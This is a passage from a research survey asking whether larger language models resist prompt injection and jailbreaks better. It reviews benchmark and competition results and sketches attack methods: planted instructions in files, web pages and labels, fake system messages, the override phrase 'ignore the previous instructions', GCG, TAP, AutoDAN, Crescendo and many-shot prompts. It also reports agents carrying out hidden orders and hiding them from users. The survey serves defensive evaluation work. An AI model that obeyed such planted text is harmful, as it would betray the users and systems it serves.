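Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they reached a given level of resistance after fewer rounds and so with fewer examples. They were also less compute-efficient, because each example costs more to process in a larger model. Suppose a 1B model needs 12 rounds and a 12B model needs 4. The larger model uses a third as many examples, but each costs 12 times as much, so the total bill is four times higher. (These round counts are invented; only the direction comes from the study.)

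A larger model will make better use of realistic attack examples when a developer has few of them. If examples are plentiful but compute is limited, a small model can reach the same resistance with less compute by training for longer. Large models that started out more resistant stayed ahead after adversarial training, but their lead did not grow.

Size mattered more when the attack changed after training. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia spam classifiers against attack tokens at the end of the prompt, then moved the tokens to a point 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No size resisted reliably when the tokens were at the start. An attacker who plants text in an email can also put it somewhere the defender didn't expect, so the advantage for larger models may matter for agents. But small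 models gained more than large ones when the training used random tokens and the test used GCG.

### Whether attack or defence gains from more compute

Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' spending. For each amount of compute that a defender puts into adversarial training, they estimated how much an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the trend is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to this formula:

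A = k · Dˢ

D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's compute on a single input, s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. Doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ, so with a slope of 1 the attacker must double its compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up with a proportionally smaller increase. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

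Yet Howe and colleagues think defence could win in the long run, because a defender can also move to a larger model. In their results, the lines for larger models were higher relative to parity, where attack and defence use the same compute. A defender who keeps increasing both model size and adversarial training moves from one line to the next and avoids the poor return of staying on one. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

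That condition is doubtful. Part of the rise comes from having to run a larger model at each step of an attack, which increases the compute an attack needs without making the model harder to fool per attempt. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. The comparison also assumes that attackers keep using the same methods. A method that needed less compute would lower every line.

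The larger problem for agent security is that the study mostly used classification tasks. The models had no tools, and the attacker's text was a string of tokens that contained no instruction. An attacker who writes a convincing email by hand uses almost no compute, so the formula can't estimate the effort a prompt injection takes. The study better supports a narrower claim, that making a model larger is not a dependable defence when every size gets the same training on a task.

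### Agents from the same family

In *INFUSE*, the October 2026 benchmark with planted instructions in computing tasks, Nguyen and colleagues gave each model a command line in a sandbox and let it run one command per turn. They hid 56 attacks in places the agent would read while working, such as project files and the output of its own commands. The attacks included orders to create an administrator account or install a malicious software package.

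Their results include three pairs from the same family. The table shows results under both scoring methods and the judge's figures for tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | Attack success (judge) | Attack success (automatic checks) | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% |
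| Gemma-3-27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 14.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |

In the Llama and Gemma pairs, the larger model was both more capable and less often compromised, so incompetence can't explain its lower rate. Much of the gap seems to come from attacks that the smaller models began but didn't finish, which the judge counts as compromises but the automatic checks usually don't. By the judge's count, Llama-3.2-3B's compromise rate was nearly 8 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8B's, but by the automatic checks it was only 2.3 points higher. The Gemma gap also shrinks, from 4.9 points to 2.0. With 1,600 to 2,000 runs per model, a gap of about 2 points could be chance.

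The two Llama models differ in release as well as size. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't complete the same number of runs for each model (1,977 for the smaller Gemma and 1,622 for the larger). Because average attack success ranged from 4.6% on the safest task to 51.6% on the most dangerous, a slightly different mix of tasks could account for some of the gap.

The Qwen comparison is also complicated by a difference in context length. Nguyen and colleagues gave the 14B model a context of about 8,000 tokens and the 32B model about 16,000. The larger model could therefore keep more of its work in context, which may have given it more chances to read an injected instruction and act on it. Both Llama models and both Gemma models had a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

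### Llama 8B against Llama 70B

Several recent tests include both Llama 8B and Llama 70B. Nguyen and colleagues ran both models on the same 400 combinations of task and attack, so unequal task mixes can't skew the comparison. They then repeated the runs with the Meta-SecAlign version of each model, which is trained to resist prompt injection.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested the two sizes in AgentDojo's simulated workplace with two types of planted instruction. The larger model was more resistant than the smaller one to one type but less resistant to the other.

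*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (Brooker, 2026) used a task without tools. The models read NOTAMs, the official notices that warn pilots of hazards such as closed runways, and assessed an airport's safety. Some notices contained planted text meant to make the airport seem safer than it was.

| Test | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line agent (Nguyen and colleagues) | 25.8% | 29.6% |
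| The same agent, with injection training | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Workplace agent, direct orders (Szczepaniak and colleagues) | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| Workplace agent, another type of planted instruction | 18.6% | 26.1% |
| Aviation notices (Brooker) | 63.9% | 63.2% |

In the workplace test, the 70B model would seem almost immune if tested only with direct orders, but it looks clearly worse than the 8B model with the other type of instruction. Both models were Llama 3.1, so a change of release can't explain the reversal. The command-line and aviation tests showed no clear difference between the two sizes, but their 70B model was a newer release, Llama 3.3, so the models differed in release as well as size.

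The runs with injection training are a small-scale counterpart to Howe and colleagues' adversarial training. The 70B model's attack success rate started slightly higher than the 8B model's and ended slightly lower, falling by 74% compared with 55%. This fits the idea that a larger model benefits more from the same training, but the evidence is thin because the margins of error for the final rates overlap (8.7–15.0% for the 8B model and 5.5–10.8% for the 70B model).

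The effect of size can also depend on the input format. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) compares models from several families on web pages with planted instructions. When the pages arrived as plain text, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time on small models and 2.4% to 3.4% on the other size groups. The gap was mostly confined to plain text. With raw HTML, models often failed before producing a usable answer, so low attack success there didn't show resistance.

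### Ceilings and hidden sizes

An attack that beats nearly every model can't show whether one size resists better than another. This problem affected an informal test of 42 models, which was submitted to the online forum LessWrong in 2026 and rejected under the forum's rule against AI-written text, so its numbers deserve little weight. In that test, gpt-oss 20B and 120B each failed 80 of 90 trials, which left almost no room for the smaller model to do worse. Results differed more across Nvidia's Nemotron 3 range, where the compromise rate fell from 94% for the smallest model to 34% for the flagship, though Nvidia may simply have hardened the flagship more. The two gpt-oss models are also closer in size than their names suggest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and by OpenAI's figures they use 3.6B and 5.1B parameters per token. The larger model has nearly six times the total parameters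 but only 1.4 times the active ones.

Brooker's test gives a better comparison of the same pair because the attacks succeeded less often, which left plenty of room for a difference in either direction. The success rate was 57.1% on gpt-oss 20B and 56.7% on gpt-oss 120B. With about 145 answers per model, the test could still have missed a true gap of around 11 points. Brooker also did not run this comparison without attacks. In a related test, the judges marked 7.4% of answers to clean notices as compromised, so some of the failures counted in this comparison may have been ordinary mistakes.

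These results suggest that adding total parameters did little for gpt-oss on this task. They can't show what would happen if active parameters also rose sixfold, since the two models have nearly the same number of them.

### Ladders on which the larger model does worse

GPT-3 is the oldest of these model families. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports tests from 2022 in which the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, was about four times as vulnerable as the smallest, with 350 million. The paper's explanation is that the smaller models were worse at following instructions of any kind. Vulnerability didn't rise with every increase in size, since Babbage was more vulnerable than the larger Curie.

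A similar pattern appears in newer models when they rank search results. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested whether planted text could change which document a model ranked as most relevant. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were usually easier to fool. The main exception was the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6B parameters, which one attack fooled 99.9% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that the larger of two Gemma 3 models was safer as a command-line agent, so a family can evidently become more resistant with size in one job and less resistant in another.

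*Indirect Prompt Injection in Small Language Models* tested Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, and concluded that better instruction-following made the 3B model more vulnerable than the 1.5B one. But each model faced only three attacks, and the results for those two models differ on just one. The 3B model failed that one because it described the hidden text, which the test counted as a leak, not because it carried out an order. The models also had no tools to misuse. In the larger Qwen-2.5 scan by Yu and colleagues, attack success did not rise steadily with size.

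Size is only one possible reason when attack success falls steadily from the bottom to the top of a developer's range, as it did for the three Claude 4.5 models in the public competition. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran that competition, concluded that model family and training method mattered more than raw capability.

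## Size compared across model families

Anyone who applies a size threshold to models from many developers is using parameter count to predict how well each model resists planted instructions. Comparisons across model families test how accurate that prediction would be. They can't isolate the effect of size, but if size predicted resistance well, a threshold could be useful even if nobody knew why it worked.

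### How the Arena compared 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues ran the largest public comparison, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, as a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Four scenarios belonged to a pilot round, so the published success rates cover the other 37.

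The rules favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper limits for single-turn attacks. They also hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, which kept people from concentrating on a model with a poor reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers.

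Some developers run separate filters in front of their models, and the Arena's organizers asked them to switch the filters off. This makes the Arena a fairer comparison of hosted and open-weight models than most.

To succeed, an attack had to cause harm and hide it from the user. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. A language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack, and the reply needed at least a 7 on each. An attack had to pass both checks in 32 scenarios, only the program's check in 7, and only the language model's in 2.

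Attack success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. At least one attack worked on Gemini in all 37 scenarios, but on Opus in only 13. The computer-operating scenarios raised Gemini's rate considerably, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time there, compared with 8.9% in the tool scenarios. Three other models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign, skipped the computer scenarios because they can't read images. Gemini would still have ranked last without those scenarios, though by a smaller margin.

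### What separates the three Claude models

The Claude 4.5 models show the clearest ordering by size in the Arena, but part of the difference between them comes from the concealment rule. Attacks that got Haiku to take the harmful action also passed the second judge 41.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Opus. Dividing each model's attack success rate by this share gives a rough estimate of how often the model took the harmful action at all.

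| Model | Attack success | Harmful actions that also passed the second judge | Implied rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

Attacks succeeded 2.6 times as often on Haiku as on Opus, but Haiku took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often, so a good part of Opus's lead seems to come from replies that revealed the attack. Such a reply helps a user who reads it carefully, but by then the agent may already have sent a file or deleted a record. The ratios are rough because the published rates are rounded and nine scenarios used a single judge.

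The three models also ran with different settings. Dziemian and colleagues ran Haiku with thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, switched on, but switched it off for the two more expensive models. Most of the other models also ran with it off, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 ran with it on. If thinking helps a model resist, as Bazinska and colleagues found for most models they tested, Haiku would have done worse without it, and the true gap between the tiers is wider than the measured one. If thinking hurts, the true gap is narrower.

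### Attacks that carry over to other models

Replaying attacks that had already worked shows how much a model's apparent safety depends on which model they first succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of these attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They arranged the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each model the attacks had originally succeeded against and a column for each model they were replayed against.

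| Attacks that had originally beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks usually transfer from resistant models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. Opus's overall replay rate of 2.5% is low partly because only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had been shown to work on it. The three most vulnerable source models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL, together supplied 935.

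This matters for any test of model size that reuses old attacks. If a researcher develops attacks on a small open-weight model, which is free to attack as often as they like, and then replays them on a flagship, the flagship will probably look almost immune, as Opus did against the Qwen attacks. Attacks written for the flagship itself could produce a very different result.

Models from several developers shared some weaknesses. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a flaw common to the ways developers train models to follow instructions. If they are right, choosing a larger model from the same generation would not reliably avoid it.

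The replay also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Attacks succeeded on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had worked on it. But even if all 344 worked on it again, its rate on the other 2,335 attacks would still be about 37%, while Gemini 3 Pro's could be no higher than about 18%. The newer model therefore resisted these attacks at least twice as well. However, participants never could tailor attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so it may be more vulnerable than the replay suggests.

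Both are "Pro" models, so the improvement came between generations of the same tier. Google has not said whether Gemini 3 Pro is larger, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

### What 13 models can say about capability

In the Arena, attacks tended to succeed less often on more capable models, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). The sample of thirteen models is too small to show that capability makes no difference.

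A confidence interval shows how little the data settle. The standard method converts r to a quantity z whose sampling error is easier to work with, adds and subtracts a margin that depends only on the number of models n, and converts the two ends back:

z = artanh(r), with 95% limits at z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = −0.31 and n = 13, z is −0.32 and the margin is 0.62, so the limits for z are −0.94 and 0.30. Converting these back gives a 95% interval for r of about −0.74 to 0.29. At the lower end, capability would account for more than half of the variation in attack success between models (0.74² ≈ 0.55), while at the upper end, more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. The data are therefore compatible with a strong protective link or with none. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.31 from zero would take about 40 models.

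Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the 13 models are independent, but three were Claude 4.5 models, two were from the GPT-5 series and two were Amazon Nova models. Models from one developer share much of their training, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

The correlation is also with scores on the GPQA Diamond science test, not with model size. Only four of the 13 models have public parameter counts, and the smallest, SecAlign, has 70 billion. The Arena results therefore don't show how an 8B model, which can run on a laptop, would compare.

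Models of similar capability can differ in resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. This difference is the main evidence for the organizers' view that model family and training matter more than capability.

They point out that the result agrees with ART, an earlier public competition that Zou and colleagues reported in 2025. ART tested agents that call tools, but it lacked the later competition's coding and computer scenarios and did not require attackers to conceal the attack. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from an unconnected group, because Zou, Dziemian and several others worked on both competitions.

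### Testing one step of an agent

The b³ benchmark by Bazinska and colleagues covers 34 models. It tests them on "threat snapshots", each of which captures an agent at the moment when the attacker's text is in the model's context, rather than running the agent from start to finish. This design removes some of the ways a model can appear secure only because it is incompetent.

In one snapshot, a travel planner has just loaded several web pages for a week's trip to Armenia, and one page contains an attack meant to put a phishing link in the itinerary. The model receives everything the planner would have in its context at that moment and writes one response, and the benchmark measures how much of the link appears in it. A model can't avoid the attack by failing to find the page, and it doesn't need to complete a long chain of tool calls to carry out the attack. The first step of the four-step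 formula always happens and the last is short, so the result depends mostly on whether the model understands the planted text and obeys it.

There are ten such applications, each with three levels of protection: a basic system prompt, a stricter one, and the basic one with the model also judging its own output. To collect attacks, Bazinska and colleagues turned the snapshots into a game. Its 947 players submitted 194,331 different attacks against seven models, and 10,935 of these scored highly enough to count as successful. The researchers retried the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the 210 with the highest average scores. These averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks they released publicly.

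Each model then faced 21 attacks in each of the 30 snapshots, five times over, which comes to 3,150 responses. Its vulnerability score V is the average of the scores s for all of them:

V = (1/3,150) · Σ s

A lower V is better. V isn't quite an attack success rate, because an attack that only partly works earns partial credit.

Bazinska and colleagues plotted V against total parameters for the open-weight models and found only a limited trend. To include the closed models, they used the price of a million input and a million output tokens as a rough proxy for size, and again found only a limited trend. Price is a poor proxy because it also reflects the developer's profit margin and, in a mixture-of-experts model, depends more on active parameters than on total parameters.

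Scores from runs with reasoning switched on show why neither graph has a clear slope.

| Range | Cheaper or smaller models | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nano 0.38, Mini 0.31 | GPT-5 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite 0.53, Flash 0.50 | Pro 0.36 |
| gpt-oss | 20B 0.45 | 120B 0.44 |
| Claude 4 | Sonnet 4 0.25 | Opus 4 0.31 |

Higher-tier models resisted prompt injection better than lower-tier ones in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 ranges, almost equally well in gpt-oss, and less well in Claude 4. But the differences between developers were as large as those within a range. GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in its range, scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive in Google's. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b (0.45) did better than the larger Qwen3-32B (0.59), and both did worse than Kimi K2 Thinking (0.34), which has about a trillion parameters.

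Capability predicted security better than size did. Bazinska and colleagues found a clear correlation between security and scores on an index of agent skills, although the two most capable models on that index, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. The Arena's weak correlation doesn't contradict this, because its interval is wide enough to include a real link. The studies also measured different skills, with Bazinska and colleagues using agent tasks and the Arena using science questions.

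b³ provides limited evidence about planted emails because in four of its ten applications the attacker is the user, who types the attack straight into the chat. Bazinska and colleagues report that the ranking of models stayed roughly the same when they looked at direct and indirect attacks separately, so the inclusion of direct attacks probably doesn't explain the weak trend with size.

The second problem is harder to dismiss. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in the final ranking, but part of its lead may be due to nobody having written attacks for it. The seven models in the game included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none of the newest models in the ranking, and the Arena's transfer matrix suggests that attacks developed on weaker models often fail on stronger ones. Bazinska and colleagues checked whether the seven game models were at a disadvantage, and found that on average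 they scored about the same as the others. But the others included both old and new models, so the average could still hide an advantage for the newest.

### From 1.5 billion parameters to a trillion

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) tested 20 models from ten families, ranging from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. The study is about contamination, in which a false fact, preference, instruction or persona gets into an agent's working state and changes its later answers. In one scenario, the model is told that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, and in another, to always recommend Python.

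Every model was susceptible, with contamination rates from 20% to 100%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-coder 1.5B, had the lowest rate, while the largest, Kimi K2, had a rate of 50%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 100%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both had rates of 69%.

Wang fitted a straight line relating contamination rate to the logarithm of model size for the seven models tested under the same protocol. The slope is the change in contamination rate for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a positive slope means that larger models were more susceptible. The fit was not statistically significant (R² = 0.25, p = 0.256), and the interval for the slope included zero. The slopes below are recomputed from the published rates, with each model weighted equally.

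| Models included | Change per tenfold increase in size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The seven with a matched protocol | +20 points | −20 to +60 |
| All 20 | +6 points | −5 to +17 |
| All except the two smallest | −6 points | −15 to +4 |

The seven-model result is almost uninformative, since it is consistent with a tenfold larger model being 20 points safer or 60 points worse. Six of the seven models have between 1.5B and 14B parameters. The seventh, GPT-4o, strongly influences the fitted line because it is so much larger, but its size of 200B is an estimate. Wang describes the result as a failure to detect an effect at this sample size and warns against treating it as evidence that no effect exists.

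With all 20 models the interval is much tighter. Taken at face value, it rules out any large benefit from size, because at best, ten times the parameters lowers the rate by 5 points. But the upward slope depends on two models, the 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-coder, and disappears without them. Wang suspects that these two had low rates because they were too weak to follow the injected instruction along with the real one. If so, they are another case of security by incompetence, and the slope is not good evidence that small models are safer.

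The scoring adds more uncertainty than the slope does. For this comparison, Wang used a detector that combined keyword matching with semantic similarity. In a separate check, keyword matching wrongly flagged 83% of the factual answers that a language-model judge had cleared, because a reply such as "not Lyon, but Paris" contains the word "Lyon". Four of the ten scenarios involve false facts. Llama-3.1-8B was contaminated in 100% of runs here but only 50% in another of the study's experiments, which used a language-model judge and fewer scenarios. Llama-3.3-70B was also at 50% in that experiment.

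These results also apply only loosely to prompt injection, because some of the contamination went into the system prompt, where developers put their real instructions. A model that finds "always recommend Python" there and does so is behaving as its developers intended. Unlike a planted email, a false entry in the system prompt doesn't test whether the model notices that an instruction came from the wrong place.

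### An 8B model that resisted where a 70B model did not

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) reports a counterexample, from a simulated robot, to the claim that a larger model is always at least as safe. The robot's camera reads text from labels on objects, a language model turns the text into an instruction to go to zone A or zone B, and the robot drives there. The attacker's label starts with zone A and adds text meant to send the robot to zone B. Dorzhiev tried three such labels. One contained a direct instruction to ignore earlier instructions, one imitated a system message, and one imitated the markers that separate parts of a conversation.

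| Model | Parameters | Direct override | Fake system message | Fake conversation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B (about 13B active) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The 70B Llama obeyed the direct override every time, and the 8B one never did. Both models failed completely on the other two labels, so the smaller model was safer against one attack out of three. Dorzhiev thinks training may have taught the 7B and 8B models to react to typical override phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". The other two labels presented the order as a system message or conversation marker, and both small models obeyed them.

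The figures are less precise than 100 runs each would suggest. Each column uses a single fixed text, and the models ran at temperature 0, which makes them give nearly the same answer every time, so 100 runs are little more informative than one. They reliably show what Llama-3-8B does with that label, but a slightly different wording might have reversed the result. DeepSeek's figure in the last column, the only one not near 0% or 100%, also counts about 15 runs that timed out as failed attacks. Without them, the success rate would be about 72%.

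The setup also makes an attack hard to distinguish from an ordinary command. The robot takes its legitimate orders from labels, and the model receives the label's text as the user's message. When one label names zone A and then zone B, a model that chooses zone B may be following the latest order from its only source of orders. An email assistant, by contrast, has a separate request from the user to compare with the email.

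Dorzhiev acknowledges that the models differ not only in size but also in family, training and, for DeepSeek, hosting service. The two Llama models also come from different releases. The result refutes the claim that larger models are always safer, but only for one attack. It does not support preferring the smaller model, which two of the three labels defeated every time.

### When the small model is also the old one

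Studies that do find small models less safe often compare an old small model with new large ones. In the Wharton business school report *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden text in a student essay or research paper could get an AI grader to raise the mark. Each model graded each of 72 student papers and 72 research papers ten times without hidden text and ten times in each of six versions with it. The six versions had either one sentence or a long paragraph hidden at the beginning, middle or end.

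Planted text raised the marks given by three recent flagships, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. It raised the marks given by the fourth model, GPT-4o mini, by nearly 20 points. Lack of skill is unlikely to distort this test much, because giving a higher mark takes little skill. GPT-4o mini apparently did obey planted orders more readily than the flagships.

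Wanjura and colleagues conclude that smaller models remain a significant risk. But the only small model in their study, GPT-4o mini, was also the oldest. Without another small or old model for comparison, the study can't show whether size or age made the difference.

| | Older generation | Recent generation |
|---|---|---|
| Small or cheap | GPT-4o mini: up nearly 20 points | Not tested |
| Flagship | Not tested | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2: up 2.6 points on average |

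Results for either of the two missing cases, a recent small model or an older flagship such as GPT-4o, would help separate the effect of size from that of age. If a recent small model also raised its marks by 20 points, size would be the likelier explanation, while a rise of only 2 or 3 points would suggest age. The reverse would hold for an older flagship.

The flagships also differed from one another. Opus 4.5 barely reacted to any version. Gemini 3 Pro scored the longer research papers more than 10 points higher when planted text came at the beginning or in the middle, but no higher when it came at the end. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, was most vulnerable to text at the end. A study that planted text only at the end of each paper would have missed Gemini's weakness and made the difference between old and new models look even larger.

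Other tests suggest what result might fill the empty cell for recent small models, though none involved grading. In the command-line tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded about four times as often on GPT-4o-mini as on the newer GPT-5-Nano. Both are budget models, so tier is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. In the Arena, attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model in its range, less than a sixth as often as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship from an earlier generation than the one in the Wharton study.

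## Jailbreaks, and what an attack costs against larger models

Researchers have tested jailbreaks across many more model sizes than they have prompt injections, and a few have measured how much computing power a successful jailbreak takes. Only some of these results apply to agents, because a planted instruction, unlike a jailbreak, may involve an action that is harmless in itself.

### From chatbots to agents

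One successful attack on GPT-5 in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* illustrates the difference. The agent was asked to read a bill in which the attacker had put false payment details, formatted like a real supplier's. GPT-5 remarked that the account number looked odd and asked for confirmation, but still used the attacker's details. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help much against this attack, because paying a bill isn't dangerous.

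The same paper adapted two jailbreak methods to AgentDojo's simulated workplace: GCG, the gradient-based attack that Howe and colleagues used on classifiers, and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which a language model writes several versions of an attack, keeps the most promising ones and revises them. Jailbreak studies often report success rates above 80% for such methods. Against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, TAP reached only 45.2% and GCG 24.1%. The paper attributes the lower rates to tool use, since a hijacked agent has to make particular calls with the right arguments, while a jailbroken chatbot only has to write text.

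For agents, jailbreak studies are most useful for judging whether larger models interpret disguised instructions better and how much effort an attacker needs.

### Small models under many kinds of attack

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of small models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* They tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions. They asked each question directly and also used 11 jailbreak methods. For 61% of the models, the average attack success rate was above 40%.

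Size barely predicted that average. The rank correlation, which would be +1 if larger models always did worse and −1 if they always did better, was +0.11 and not statistically significant. Larger models did significantly worse against two attacks, AutoDAN (+0.44), which repeatedly mutates jailbreak prompts written by people, and SimpleAdaptive (+0.50), which adds an optimized string to an elaborate prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models understand such prompts better and so are more likely to follow them.

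They also tested two larger models for comparison. The table sets each beside a smaller model from the same family.

| Attack | StableLM-2 1.6B | StableLM-2 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.7% | 18.6% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| GCG | 68.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| AutoDAN | 65.7% | 85.7% | 48.6% | 10.0% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80.0% | 94.3% | 70.0% | 95.7% |
| Average of all 12 tests | 68.0% | 51.4% | 40.5% | 40.6% |

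The larger StableLM model refused direct questions far more often but was easier to break with the two elaborate attacks. The larger Qwen3 model did much better against AutoDAN and much worse against SimpleAdaptive, so its average was almost the same as the smaller model's. A test with only one of these attacks could have made either size look more resistant.

Some of the smallest models seemed safe only because they lost track of the conversation, a form of security by incompetence. Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually steers towards a harmful one, succeeded only 1.4% of the time on MobiLlama-0.5B, although the model answered 52.9% of harmful questions asked directly. Its replies to the more complex attacks were often irrelevant.

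Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, found a modest advantage for larger models across 13 models below 4B and three of 7B or 8B, slight for direct questions and clearer for jailbreaks. But they too concluded that size was not the main factor. GCG succeeded 80% of the time on their 3B Qwen model and 72% on the 1.1B TinyLlama, but only 20% on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, another small model.

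The advantage looks much larger when a study includes models of about 70B. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) put 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, wrapping every request in a published jailbreak prompt. Attacks succeeded 70.8% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 51.2% on the 7B version and 12.6% on the 72B version. Llama models showed a similar drop, from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B. However, Pal ran the small models locally with compressed weights and reached the large ones through hosted services, which may add filters. The models also used different sampling settings, and the small and large Llama models came from different releases. The drop is large enough that size could still explain much of it, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of size.

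Even in Pal's results, size was an unreliable guide to individual models. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8B parameters, had a success rate of 25.4%, compared with 41.0% for Mixtral-8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model with 47B in total and about 13B active. Other recent tests also found exceptions:

- *JailBound* (2026) found that the most vulnerable models in three families were mid-sized, at 14B for Qwen2.5, 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma.
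- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to do better, but the trend across seven models was not significant (a rank correlation of −0.64, p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded twice as often on the 7B Mistral model as on the 3B Llama model.
- *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one attack on ten OpenAI models. It never worked on GPT-5-mini but worked 1.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 14.9% on the older GPT-4.1. This is evidence about tier and generation, not parameter count.

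### When a larger model learns the attack faster

Larger models are better at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, and a 2024 attack exploited this. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a harmful question for the model to answer. The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five exchanges but worked consistently with 256.

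The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, K is the lowest level the curve can approach, and α is how fast the model learns from the prompt. A lower value on the left means that a harmful answer is more likely. Suppose K is 0 and two models both start at 4. To bring the value down to 1, a model with α = 0.25 needs 256 examples, while one with α = 0.5 needs only 16. (These numbers are illustrative.)

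Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a higher α, so the attack needed fewer examples to work on them. Anil and colleagues labelled the five sizes from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. Safety training lowered the initial chance of a harmful answer but did not reduce α, so a long enough prompt could still succeed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later reproduced the power law on only one model size, Llama-3.1-8B.

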